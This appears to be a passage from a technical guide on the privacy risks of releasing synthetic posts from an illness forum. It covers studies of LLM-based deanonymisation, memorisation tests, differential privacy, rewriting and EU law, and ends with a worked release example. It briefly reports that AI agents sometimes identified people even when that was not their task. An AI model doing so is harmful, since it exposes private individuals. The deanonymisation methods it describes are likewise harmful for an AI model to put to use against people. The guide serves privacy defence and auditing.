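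Neither AAST test covers that case, in which the attacker would compare synthetic forum posts with real posts of the same kind from another forum. An auditor can run this comparison with the held-out posts from the single-post attribution test, grouped by member.

### Facts instead of style

Even a perfect change of style leaves the content in place. In one of the AAST paper's examples, four posts by a Reddit user mention a parent's diagnosis, a former religion, an employer's help with tuition fees and a friend's return from missionary work. Both versions of AAST changed the wording thoroughly, but the one with Mistral-Small kept all four details and the one with Phi-4 removed only the help with tuition fees. According to the paper's limitations section, private topics and events can remain.

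Facts from several posts can together identify a person, just as habits of style can. In a country of 60 million people, an illness that affects one in 10,000 has 6,000 patients. If a synthetic post mentions the writer's county, and 1% of the population lives there, about 60 of those patients remain. If another post mentions that the writer teaches, as 2% of people do, only about one remains. None of the three facts identifies anyone alone, and the posts don't need to be similar in style.

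Until recently, using such clues on ordinary prose took an investigator hours of reading and searching. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their main evidence is what people write about, whereas most authorship research tries to keep a shared topic from influencing the result.

Their first experiment used 338 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from the discussion site Hacker News. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest. About 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

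Other groups were harder to identify. The model identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit, but only 9 of 36 people who had posted there for career advice. After the researchers removed the identifiers, many of the career posts contained little beyond general talk about software jobs.

The researchers also tested the model on partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published about scientists' use of AI. Among 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the model correctly identified nine and named the wrong person for two. The researchers judged for themselves which identifications were correct, because nobody had published a list of the participants.

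### Matching accounts on a large scale

In a second group of experiments, the attacker had two collections of profiles and no web search, and had to find the pairs that belonged to the same person. The attack extracts facts from each person's text, searches for similar profiles, compares the best candidates in detail, and estimates how likely the match is to be correct.

In the largest of these experiments, the attacker searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. An attacker who wanted 99% of the proposed matches to be right could find 45.1% of the owners, or about 445 people, with four or five wrong matches. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on film ratings released by Netflix, found 0.1%, or one person.

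A large pool of candidates gave little protection. At 90% precision, the attack found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000.

The amount of shared content mattered much more. In another experiment, the researchers used only the opinions that 9,781 Reddit users expressed about films in different communities. At 90% precision, the attack matched 3.1% of those who mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more. A forum member who mentions an unremarkable detail in every post builds up the same kind of identifying profile.

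Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested AI agents on the original Netflix problem. In the version with the fewest clues, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. In other tests, agents sometimes linked records to individuals even when identifying people wasn't part of the task. A researcher who uses an agent to analyse the forum's synthetic posts could therefore learn a member's name by accident.

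### Limits of the evidence

Lermen and colleagues needed people whose identities they could check, so they used forum accounts that linked to a LinkedIn profile. People who post such links aren't trying to hide and are probably easier to identify than most. The researchers removed the links, but these users may still have written freely about employers and projects that a more cautious user would have left out. The researchers acknowledge that the 338 edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

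In other experiments, they split one account's history in two and treated the halves as different people. This gives a reliable answer key, but the halves are probably more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. The language models may also have seen some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts in training.

Everyone in the LinkedIn experiment had a Hacker News account. An employer that searches the illness forum for its staff will mostly be looking for people who aren't there, which lowers precision just as it does in membership inference. Suppose the attack correctly matches 45% of the people who have an account, matches 0.4% of them to the wrong account, and matches 1% of the people without an account to someone else's. If everybody has an account, 99% of the matches are right, but if only one person in 100 has one, that falls to 31%.

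An attacker can respond by accepting only the most certain matches. From their experiment with Reddit histories split by date, Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, an attack could find about 9% of those people at 90% precision. This estimate is shaky because it requires no more than about one false match per million people who have no matching account, and the researchers tested about 5,000 such people. Finding no false matches among 5,000 people is compatible with a true rate of 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%.

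### When synthetic text keeps the facts of a life

In all their experiments, Lermen and colleagues identified people from text those people had written, or from summaries of it. The closest test on synthetic text is in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026). Wen and Li collected facts about 822 people from public web pages and had a language model write an imaginary interview with each about using AI at work. The model wrote every answer from a list of facts, so the interviews had the model's style and the person's details. The researchers then removed names and other direct identifiers.

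The five best attackers, all of which could search the web, identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the people. On average, only about half of the collected facts were stated or implied in an interview. Three models also identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching, from what they had learnt in training. So attackers can still identify a person from synthetic text that has none of that person's writing style.

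However, the result doesn't give a rate for the illness forum. Wen and Li chose people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and had web pages about their work, and they built the interviews from facts on those pages, so the attacker was looking for pages that certainly existed. An attacker can't find a forum member by searching for her diagnosis if she has told nobody outside the forum about it, but her job, town and hobbies may lead to her. The synthetic posts then reveal the diagnosis.

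Synthetic text often gets details wrong, but these accidental errors probably protect people less than deliberate ones, because they fall on random details and leave many of the identifying ones correct. In one AAST rewrite, for example, the parent who had trouble with technology changed from the mother to the father. Wen and Li tested deliberate errors by replacing identifying details with plausible false ones, which halved the attackers' average accuracy. Several models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription mistakes.

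Removing names alone often leaves people identifiable. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) used 53 real interviews from which an agent had already identified the speaker or a small group that included the speaker. After a standard tool had removed names and similar identifiers, three attackers still succeeded with 26 to 40 of the interviews. After a language model had rewritten the interviews to hide personal attributes, they succeeded with 10 to 12. A newer method, which also looks for unusual details specific to each interview, reduced this to between zero and seven. These rewrites are similar to the forum operator's record-by-record method, so the results are good evidence that such rewriting can leave a person identifiable, and that it matters a lot which facts are changed.

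None of these studies tested an attack that combines facts from an account's many synthetic posts in a released file and uses web searches to identify the person. The AAST experiments use many posts per account, but their attacks are designed to recognise authors from the text alone. The web-search experiments use one interview or profile at a time. There are also no comparable results for fine-tuned models, which can mix one member's job with another's diagnosis. This mixing can produce false matches, but a rare combination of facts about one member may still appear unchanged in the output.

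The forum's auditor can begin to fill this gap without searching the web. For each synthetic account, the auditor lists the facts about the writer across all the posts and counts how many members in the archive match all of them. If Ruth's rewrites mention a transplant, twin sons and a job at a school, and she is the only member with all three, the combination singles her out even if no post contains more than one of them. To test whether strangers could then find her name, the auditor can ask for volunteers and have a web-search agent try to identify them from their synthetic posts. The volunteers need to know that the agent's queries may send details of their illness to a search company.

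## Reducing the risk when training, generating and rewriting

The forum's operator can reduce the risk while preparing the archive, while training or prompting the model, and after generating the posts. Most of the measures target copied text, and several leave a member's style unchanged.

### Removing duplicates

Models memorise repeated text more easily, so removing duplicates is a sensible first step. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) measured how repetition in fine-tuning data affects memorisation. They generated 5,000 fictitious patient records and added 100 canaries, each describing an invented patient who took a drug with a made-up name such as "Mabsartinib". Each canary appeared 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times. They fine-tuned two open-weight models for two passes over the data, gave each model a canary's record up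 to the drug name, and calculated the probability that the model would produce the name.

Qwen3.5-4B had a 16% chance of producing a name it had seen in one record and a 99% chance of producing one it had seen in 64. For gpt-oss-20b, a larger model from OpenAI, the chance rose from about one in 37,000 to 69%. Removing duplicates would therefore have prevented nearly all extraction from gpt-oss-20b but left a substantial risk with Qwen3.5-4B.

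The operator should also look for near-copies, since a model can memorise a diagnosis from ten slightly different posts. It should remove quoted messages and signatures too. Deleting a member's motto makes the member harder to recognise, but otherwise this step does little to prevent authorship attribution, because Ruth's 20 posts all sound like her even though they are all different.

### Capping posts per member

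The operator can also limit how many posts each member contributes. Ponomareva and colleagues note that keeping several posts per person often works better than keeping one, because the data is larger and more varied. They cite a suggestion by Charles and colleagues to set the limit at the median number of posts per user. If the forum's median is eight, the operator keeps eight of Ruth's 20 posts and eight of a regular's 300.

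Capping the number of posts per person helps more against attribution than against memorisation, because an attacker has fewer posts to combine. A model can still memorise a phone number in one of the remaining posts.

If Ruth's post quotes another member, it contains both people's words and should count towards both caps. Ponomareva and colleagues describe an algorithm for selecting such posts. In each round, everyone who is still below the cap proposes posts, and a post goes into the dataset only if all the people connected with it propose it.

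### Removing personal details

Simple rules can find details with a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, but finding names and street addresses usually requires a trained model. Ponomareva and colleagues prefer realistic replacements to placeholders such as "NAME" because placeholders can make the synthetic text worse. Realistic replacements also make it harder for a reader to spot a real name that the rules or model missed.

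Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this measure with OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which replaced names, addresses and identity numbers with placeholders. The made-up drug names stayed in the records, and Qwen still had a 7% chance of producing a name that appeared in one record and a 94% chance of producing one that appeared in 64. The filter isn't designed to remove drug names, but a rare treatment can identify a forum member just as an address can. In the researchers' published example, the filter also left in the patient's exact date of birth.

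Removing names leaves a writer's habits of style in the text. The AAST experiments showed that removing links, hashtags, emojis and numbers as well can make attribution much harder, but removing numbers deletes doses and dates that researchers may need.

### Private training step by step

Private training limits how much any single post can change the model. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Like ordinary training, it uses gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, and it gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make a text more probable. DP-SGD repeats five steps:

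1. Pick a random batch, with every post having the same small chance of selection.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each post in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients: if one is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the intended batch size B and adjust the parameters.

With gᵢ for the gradient of post i and ‖gᵢ‖ for its length, the adjustment follows

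(1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise ]

Suppose C and σ are both 1. Ruth's post with her phone number is unusual, so its gradient has a length of 5. Clipping reduces this to 1, so the most the post can add in any direction is about the size of the noise. If 500 other posts in the batch describe the same side effect and their gradients point the same way, they add up to as much as 500, which the noise barely changes. The model therefore learns what many posts share and very little that appears in only one.

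Each round adds to the total privacy loss, so the operator has to keep an account. By simple addition, 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.01 each give a total of 10. A better formula uses the fact that losses from independent noise rarely all go in the same direction. For k rounds,

total ε = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

where δ′ is a small added probability that the limit fails. With δ′ = 0.00001, the total is 1.6 instead of 10. Modern accounting software gives tighter limits still, partly because a post outside a batch can't affect that round. In practice, the operator chooses the total ε and the number of rounds, and the software works out how much noise they require.

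Implementation mistakes can weaken the guarantee without any visible sign. Many programs shuffle the posts and process them in order, while the accounting assumes a fresh random selection in each round. Ponomareva and colleagues cite findings that the true ε can then be up to four times the reported value. They also recommend turning off "packing", which joins short posts into one training example and so changes what the guarantee protects.

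After training, the operator can generate any number of posts without increasing ε, because generation doesn't use the archive again. However, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, not forum pages used to pretrain the base model.

### Protecting a post or protecting a member

Ordinary DP-SGD protects individual training examples, which on the forum are single posts. With pure differential privacy at ε = 1 per post, Ruth's 20 posts together have a guarantee of only ε = 20. An attacker who starts out 50% certain that her posts were in the archive could in theory become 99.9999998% certain.

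DP-SGD also has a small failure probability, δ, which grows even faster. At ε = 1, the general conversion from one record to 20 multiplies δ by about 280 million. If δ was 0.00001 for one post, the converted value is far above 1, so the guarantee gives Ruth no protection.

Charles and colleagues developed two better approaches, which Ponomareva and colleagues summarise. The first caps the number of posts per user, runs ordinary DP-SGD, and calculates the user's protection more precisely than the general conversion does. The second picks users instead of posts in step 1 and clips each user's combined gradient in step 3, so Ruth can add at most C to the total, however much she has written. The second approach often gives better results for the same computation, especially when users write very differently, but the well-known software libraries don't yet include it.

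The work by Charles and colleagues dates from 2024 and appeared at a conference in 2025. Some newer research protects smaller units. For example, *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects single prompts, and the user-level training papers it cites are from 2024 and 2025.

Protecting each member also requires having enough members. Ponomareva and colleagues say that private fine-tuning typically needs at least tens of thousands of protected units. The forum's 40,000 posts would meet that requirement if each post counted as a unit, but if 2,000 members wrote them, protecting each member leaves the operator with only 2,000 units. Private fine-tuning with a strict guarantee for each member would then probably produce poor posts.

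Even a guarantee for each member can give weaker protection than the stated ε. Someone with two accounts is protected only at twice that ε. If five other members quote Ruth's diagnosis, it appears in six people's data, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per member protects it only at ε = 6.

### Generation by voting

Private Evolution avoids training altogether. The real posts only vote on text that a public model has written:

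1. Ask the model for several times as many posts as needed, without showing it the archive.
2. Convert these candidates and the real posts into embeddings.
3. Let each real post vote for the candidate closest to it in meaning.
4. Add random noise to the vote totals.
5. Keep the candidates with the highest totals, have the model reword each one several times, and return to step 2.

Suppose a candidate about nausea gets 900 votes, one about insomnia gets 15, and the noise typically changes a total by about 20. The nausea candidate will almost certainly survive. Adding or removing one real post changes one total by one vote, which the noise hides. To protect members instead of posts, the operator scales down each member's votes so that their squares add up to 1. If Ruth's 20 posts vote for 20 different candidates, each vote counts as 0.22. As with DP-SGD, every round adds to the total ε.

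The model never receives the archive, so it can copy a member's words only if it learnt them in pretraining. It also has no direct way to learn Ruth's style, because she can influence only which candidates are kept. The method should therefore reduce both copying and attribution.

The weakness of voting is text quality, because votes can only select from what the model can write. If members have invented slang for a new drug, no candidate will contain it. Reading some posts to improve the first prompt would use private information that the guarantee doesn't cover. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend voting when a collection has fewer than 5,000 records or ε is below 1. For more than 10,000 records and a looser ε, they prefer private fine-tuning, given enough computing power.

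Another method, which needs no training, puts different private posts into many prompts at once and combines the model's predictions, with added noise, to choose each new token. Every token adds to the privacy loss, which limits how much text the method can produce. At ε = 10, about 1,000 real records yield about 25 synthetic ones of 200 tokens each. At that rate, the forum's archive would yield 1,000 posts, but the operator wants 50,000.

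### Private training and rewriting compared

The October 2026 study by Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared private training with several other methods on the same patient records. The researchers ranked each canary's drug name against 6,300 made-up alternatives by the probability the model gave each. They also calculated the canary's exposure, log₂(6,301 / rank), which is 12.6 if the true name ranks first and averages about 1.4 if the ranking is random.

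| Treatment | Qwen: true name first | Qwen: mean exposure | gpt-oss: true name first | gpt-oss: mean exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 1.49 | 0% | 1.39 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86% | 12.22 | 73% | 10.98 |
| Personal details removed | 87% | 12.16 | 68% | 10.76 |
| Goldfish training | 53% | 10.38 | 37% | 8.90 |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 6.86 | 4% | 4.46 |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 2.21 | 1% | 1.71 |
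| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen | 24% | 6.94 | 6% | 4.03 |
| DP-SGD at ε = 8 | 0% | 1.74 | 0% | 1.56 |

Goldfish training skips about a quarter of the tokens when it adjusts the model, and skips the same ones in every identical copy of a passage. This should interrupt long copied passages, but the model can still learn a short secret in full if none of its tokens are skipped. A four-token name has a 32% chance of having no tokens skipped (0.75⁴), which may explain why Qwen's chance of producing a repeated name levelled off at 30% to 40%.

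DP-SGD gave the best protection of any treatment that used the records. The chance of producing a drug name stayed below one in 100 billion, even for canaries with 64 copies. However, the guarantee was ε = 8 per record, which adds up to a much weaker ε = 512 for those canaries.

The low figures may be due as much to weak learning as to the noise. DP-SGD used batches of about 512 records, while the other methods used batches of four. Over two passes through the data, DP-SGD therefore adjusted the model about 29 times, compared with about 3,670 times for the others. The researchers report the same learning rate for all of them, although private training usually needs its own settings. The privately trained models were also worse at predicting unseen records than most of the others. A model trained with better settings might have learnt more about medicine, and perhaps more about the canaries.

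The results for plain rewriting need even more caution. GPT-5.5 paraphrased each record under instructions to preserve every medical fact. In the published example, the rewrite keeps the patient's name, social security number, address and drug, so releasing it would expose the patient directly. The drug names probably ranked lower because the attack prompted the model with the original wording, which the rewrites had changed.

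The privacy-aware prompt was an instruction to replace rare or distinctive details with plausible fictional ones. It worked far better with GPT-5.5 than with the small Qwen model, and later versions of GPT-5 protected the canaries better than earlier ones. The remaining failures affected only a few patients, so an average can hide the risk to one person. Among the 20 canaries with 16 copies, Qwen had a 0.5% chance of producing one drug name, but only about a one in 100 billion chance for the next most exposed canary.

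In the researchers' example of a privacy-aware rewrite, the patient has a new name, age and address but keeps most of a long list of conditions, including a miscarriage, heart disease and a criminal record. Someone who knew her history might still recognise her. The study tested whether models memorised drug names, but not whether anyone could link the rewrites to a person or recognise who wrote the originals.

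A language model can help find risky rewrites. When GPT-5.6 compared the rewrites with the originals, its privacy scores closely followed the measured leakage (a rank correlation of 0.89). But its quality scores were misleading, because models trained on the rewrites it rated higher tended to be less capable. The operator could use such a model to decide which rewrites to inspect, but should measure the usefulness of the rewrites separately.

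### Why an audit may find nothing at ε = 10

In theory, ε = 10 allows an attacker who starts with even odds to become 99.995% certain that a record was in the data. But Amin and colleagues searched for leakage after private fine-tuning at that level and detected none.

One explanation is that the formula greatly overstates the practical risk. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that it must hold for the worst possible archive and the most exposed record. For DP-SGD, it also assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model, and it leaves out some sources of randomness. Someone who downloads the forum's synthetic posts has a much harder task. The canaries with 64 copies stayed hidden even though the formula allowed almost any leak, which fits this explanation.

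The other explanation is that the audits are too weak. To show with 95% confidence that ε is at least 10, an attack would need about 66,000 membership guesses, all correct, but the forum's whole archive has only 40,000 posts. Stronger attacks also keep finding traces that weaker ones missed, as the canary experiments on the Enron emails showed.

Both explanations can be true, and an audit that finds nothing doesn't show whether one or both are. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) called the practical effect of private training on language models unclear. Ponomareva and colleagues class ε up to 10 as reasonable, but they also call ε = 10 "formally almost vacuous" and strongly encourage audits at that level. They cite evidence that two training runs with the same ε can leak quite different amounts, so a good result for one run doesn't apply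 to another. The operator can use an audit to catch programming errors and large leaks, but not to prove that the true ε is small.

### What private methods cost

Private training can make a model less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They chose 355 of these, 124 on AI and 231 on science, to be newer than the model's pretraining data. They asked the model to write those 355 articles from their titles and used an automatic checker to compare each claim with the real article.

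| Training | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on AI topics by almost five percentage points, while private fine-tuning at ε = 8 did not raise it. Human reviewers found a larger difference. In the better articles, the source supported 54% of claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 32% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16.

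Private pretraining had a greater effect. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, 2025) presented a model pretrained at ε = 2 that got 39.5% of claims right on science topics, compared with 50.4% for a similar model without private training.

Ramesh and colleagues also taught GPT-2 made-up facts about the capitals of fictional places. With ordinary training, the model learnt facts that appeared once per pass. With private training at ε = 13 or below, it learnt none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass for 15 passes. The training set was tiny, so the threshold doesn't apply directly to the forum, but the same problem arises there. Noise that stops a model from learning Ruth's phone number can also stop it from learning a rare side effect that dozens of members report. The model may then invent a different side effect. Perplexity, a common measure of quality, can fail to reveal this problem. The private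 models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one but got fewer facts right.

In *DP-SelFT*, Wu (2026) reports better results for private fine-tuning from choosing which parts of a model to fine-tune, but describes the remaining gap with ordinary fine-tuning as substantial.

Private rewriting has a different drawback, which is that it can make personal writing read more like an impersonal report. Arnold (2026), in *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, studied two programs that rewrite one text at a time and add randomness to the choice of words. Across 9,691 web documents, the rewrites had fewer personal pronouns, direct questions, and references to time and place. The university team wants to study how patients talk about side effects, and this kind of rewriting would remove part of that.

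### Filtering the finished posts

After generation, the operator can delete every synthetic post that shares a long run of words with a source post or contains a member's personal details. This catches the most obvious leaks, including ones that earlier measures missed. But a filter for runs of 11 words lets through a copy with every tenth word changed, and it does not check writing style.

For record-by-record rewrites, the operator can run an authorship attributor and delete the posts that it confidently traces to the right member. The final test then has to use a different attributor, because filtering has already removed the posts that the first one confidently traced.

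Filtering can also undo the formal guarantee of differential privacy. The guarantee still holds after any further processing that doesn't use the private data, but a filter that compares posts with the archive uses that data again. Suppose a privately trained model often writes a certain sentence, and the filter deletes every example because Ruth once wrote the same words. Someone who knows how often the model produces the sentence could infer from its absence that the archive contains it.

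Replacing every phone number avoids this problem, because the operator doesn't need to check which ones are real. If a step needs the archive, the operator can make that step differentially private and add its ε to the total. For choosing which synthetic posts to keep, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest using ε = 9 for training and ε = 1 for the selection, for a total of 10. An operator who finds a real member's phone number in the file should still delete it. The stated ε then no longer strictly applies to the published file, and the operator should say so.

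### Authorship attribution on differentially private text

In theory, a guarantee for each member also limits attribution. Suppose an attacker's method would pick Ruth 2% of the time from synthetic files made without her posts. At ε = 1 per member, the method can pick her at most 5.4% of the time (2% × e) from files made with them, plus a small allowance for δ. A guarantee of ε = 1 per post gives no useful limit, because her style appears in all 20 of her posts.

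No published study appears to have tested authorship attribution on readable text from a privately trained generator or from private voting. The closest result is from Chim and colleagues, whose attack identified none of the authors after rewriting with differential-privacy noise, though that rewriting also destroyed much of the meaning. *SynTF* (2018) reports attribution attacks on private synthetic word counts from newsgroup posts, but these counts are not readable text. *ER-AE* (2019) proposes a private text generator designed to hide authors. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* compares methods but includes no privately trained generator.

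Arnold's results suggest that private rewriting makes people sound more alike, but he measured changes in style and did not try to identify authors. KiP also changed people's style, but attackers could still link two sets of its rewrites to each other.

The forum's operator could run the missing test using the coin toss for members described earlier. The operator would train two generators on posts from the same half of the members, one privately and one in the ordinary way, then run the same attributor on both sets of synthetic posts. If the attributor names members from the training half more often than the others for the ordinary generator but not for the private one, private training has reduced the risk of attribution. The operator should also check that the private generator's posts still describe the illness accurately, since a model that has learnt almost nothing would also pass the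 test.

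## Deciding whether to release the dataset

In the European Union, the operator's decision depends first on whether the synthetic posts are still personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so it doesn't restrict publication of the posts if they are anonymous. Otherwise, the operator needs a legal basis for publishing them and, because they concern health, must also meet one of the exceptions for sensitive data. The operator can't assume that members waived this protection by posting in a public section.

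### The European criteria for anonymity

Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if the operator or anyone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". In 2014 a group of EU regulators set out three criteria for judging this: singling out, linking and inferring. The group's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), keeps all three in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Two law firms' summaries, McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* and William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, describe the criteria roughly as follows.

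| Criterion | The data meets it if | How the forum's file could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | No unique combination of attributes isolates one person | Only Ruth has a transplant, twin sons and a job at a school |
| Linking | Nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset | Sixteen synthetic posts match Ruth's gardening posts |
| Inferring | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about the person | Ruth's employer learns that she has the illness |

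If a file fails one criterion, the operator has to analyse whether the failure lets anyone identify a person in practice, as William Fry explains. The failure alone doesn't make the file personal data. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, and the final version will replace the 2014 opinion.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concerns AI models, so it applies directly only if the operator shares the fine-tuned model. But it interprets the same definition of personal data that applies to a dataset, so it is also a useful guide to testing a file. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of obtaining personal data about the people in its training data must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average likelihood isn't enough if a few people remain exposed.

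Regulators should also consider the cost of an attack, the other information an attacker could get, and developments in technology. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. The opinion treats a successful test against known attacks as evidence of resistance to those attacks only. An operator who can't document effective measures may be in breach of the GDPR's accountability rules, even if the true risk is low.

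These duties begin before publication, because training a model on members' posts already counts as processing personal data, even if the aim is to anonymise the posts. If the operator relies on "legitimate interest" as its legal basis, members have a right to object, and the operator must check that no less intrusive method would serve the purpose. For example, if the university only needs to know how many patients report insomnia, a table of counts would be enough.

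### EDPS v SRB and the definition of personal data

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected comments from shareholders and creditors and sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the writers about this. The Court of Justice of the EU summarised its judgment on the dispute in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025).

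The court held that personal opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the people who express them, so a regulator can treat opinions as relating to their authors without examining the opinions' content or effects. It also held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people concerned. But the duty to inform those people depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them, and it applies before any transfer.

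Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. The forum's operator holds the archive and can trace many synthetic posts to members, but a university team with no other writing by those members may not be able to. If the operator publishes the file online, its readers will include employers and former partners who do have such writing. A public file therefore has to withstand much better-informed attackers than one shared only with a research team.

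The GDPR's definition of personal data was still under negotiation in late 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the amendment, data would not necessarily be personal even if someone could use it to identify a person. The EDPB and EDPS objected, and according to a spring 2026 note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, most delegations wanted to drop the amendment.

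The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations on a final text could not begin until the European Parliament agreed its own position. An operator deciding now should use the existing definition.

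### Copied passages, style and deleted posts

Anyone can use a copied phone number or full name to identify a person. A copied sentence without such details can also lead to its author if the original is still online, since a search engine may find it. If the original is gone, only people who remember it or kept a copy can trace the sentence to its author.

A recognisable style is harder to judge, because it identifies a member only to some readers. But the legal definition of personal data covers indirect identification, so text without names or copied passages can still be personal data. If an employer could trace 16 posts to Ruth with a cheap program and her old emails, those posts are probably personal data for that employer. The EDPB says, for example, that a model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic their voice can't be anonymous. A model built to write in each member's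 style raises a similar concern.

The EDPB recognises that a model can yield inaccurate personal data, so a synthetic post about a drug Ruth never took can still be personal data about her.

The posts also mention people who never joined the forum, such as members' children and doctors. An attribution test doesn't cover them. Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, pointed out in a letter about sharing Google search data that anonymising the users who generate data doesn't remove the GDPR's protection from other people in it.

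Tari and Iamnitchi warn that a synthetic version can bring a deleted post "back" and undermine the author's right to be forgotten. They note that platforms often let researchers share only post identifiers, which others can use to collect the posts again. Later researchers then can't collect a post that has been deleted. A synthetic file has no such link to the original, so its version of the post stays available after the deletion.

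The operator should remove deleted posts from the source text before training or rewriting, including copies in backups and quotations. Deletions after release are harder to handle. If the operator rewrote posts one at a time and recorded which post each rewrite came from, it can delete the matching rewrite from its own copy. If a fine-tuned model generated the dataset, no single synthetic post corresponds to the deleted one, so the operator may have to withdraw the file and train again if identifiable traces remain.

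### A worked release

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An illness forum has 5,000 members and 100,000 posts. A university team wants to follow patients over several months, so the forum's operator plans to publish synthetic posts grouped into accounts.

The operator assigns members by coin toss, 2,500 to the training half and 2,500 to the held-out half. It removes deleted posts and sets aside a fifth of each member's remaining posts as the attacker's samples. It then fine-tunes a model on the training half's other posts, with a random account code in front of each post, and generates about 50,000 posts under those codes. In each half, 800 members have written enough for the tests on groups of posts.

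The operator also writes 1,000 canaries and plants 500 of them, once each, under invented accounts that it will delete before release. The first audit gives these results:

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text unique to one member | 46 matches from the training half | 15 from the held-out half |
| Canaries flagged | 6 of 500 planted | 5 of 500 controls |
| Attribution from one post | Right member ranked first for 16 of 800 (2%) | Fewer than one by chance |
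| Attribution from 16 posts | Right member ranked first for 312 of 800 (39%) | Fewer than one by chance |

The search finds copying, with 46 of the 61 matches in the training half. If each match belongs to a different member, about 40 would be enough to rule out chance at the 5% level. The canary test finds no evidence of memorisation, but each canary appeared only once, while a member's habits appear in dozens of posts. Even for single posts, six detections out of 500 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%.

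An attacker with one post will usually fail to attribute it, but the operator is about to publish the posts in groups, so the 39% attribution result is the relevant one. The reassuring canary result doesn't offset it, because an employer could still recognise a member even though the canaries left no trace.

Most of the copied passages come from members who posted the same message several times. The operator removes the repeats, trains a new model and searches again, finding 14 matches from the training half and 12 from the held-out half, a difference easily explained by chance. The operator then deletes the posts containing those 26 matches and replaces every phone number and address in the file. Attribution from 16 posts barely changes, at 37%, because removing repeated messages leaves members' style and life stories in place.

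The operator then removes the account codes and shuffles the posts, so an attacker must find Ruth's posts before combining them. To imitate this, the auditor takes the 16 synthetic posts closest to each member's real writing and scores them as a group. At a threshold that flags 8 of the 800 held-out members (1%), the attack flags 52 of the 800 in the training half. About eight of those could be coincidences, which leaves about 44 members exposed. Most of them have posted more than 200 times.

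**Dropping the most exposed members.** Sixty members in the training half have posted that often, and they wrote 30% of its posts. The operator retrains without them and repeats all the tests. The search and the canary test again show nothing beyond chance. The grouped attack flags 11 of the remaining 740 members, compared with 7 of 740 similar members in the held-out half. This difference could easily be chance, but it is also compatible with about 12 members being exposed.

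The operator decides against public release because it can't show that the risk is insignificant for every member, and exposure would reveal an illness. It checks the facts in each post, deletes nine posts whose details fit only one member, and gives the university team access to the remaining text under a contract. It releases only a table of side effects to the public. The team can no longer follow patients over time, so the operator offers to run a limited number of analyses on the grouped posts itself and return only totals.

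### What the alternatives cost researchers

Dropping heavy posters removes many of the people who have lived with the illness longest. If they tend to have severe symptoms, the file will make the illness look milder than it is. Dropping people with rare combinations of conditions may remove the only reports of an unusual drug interaction. The operator also has to test again after each removal, because different members may then be the most exposed.

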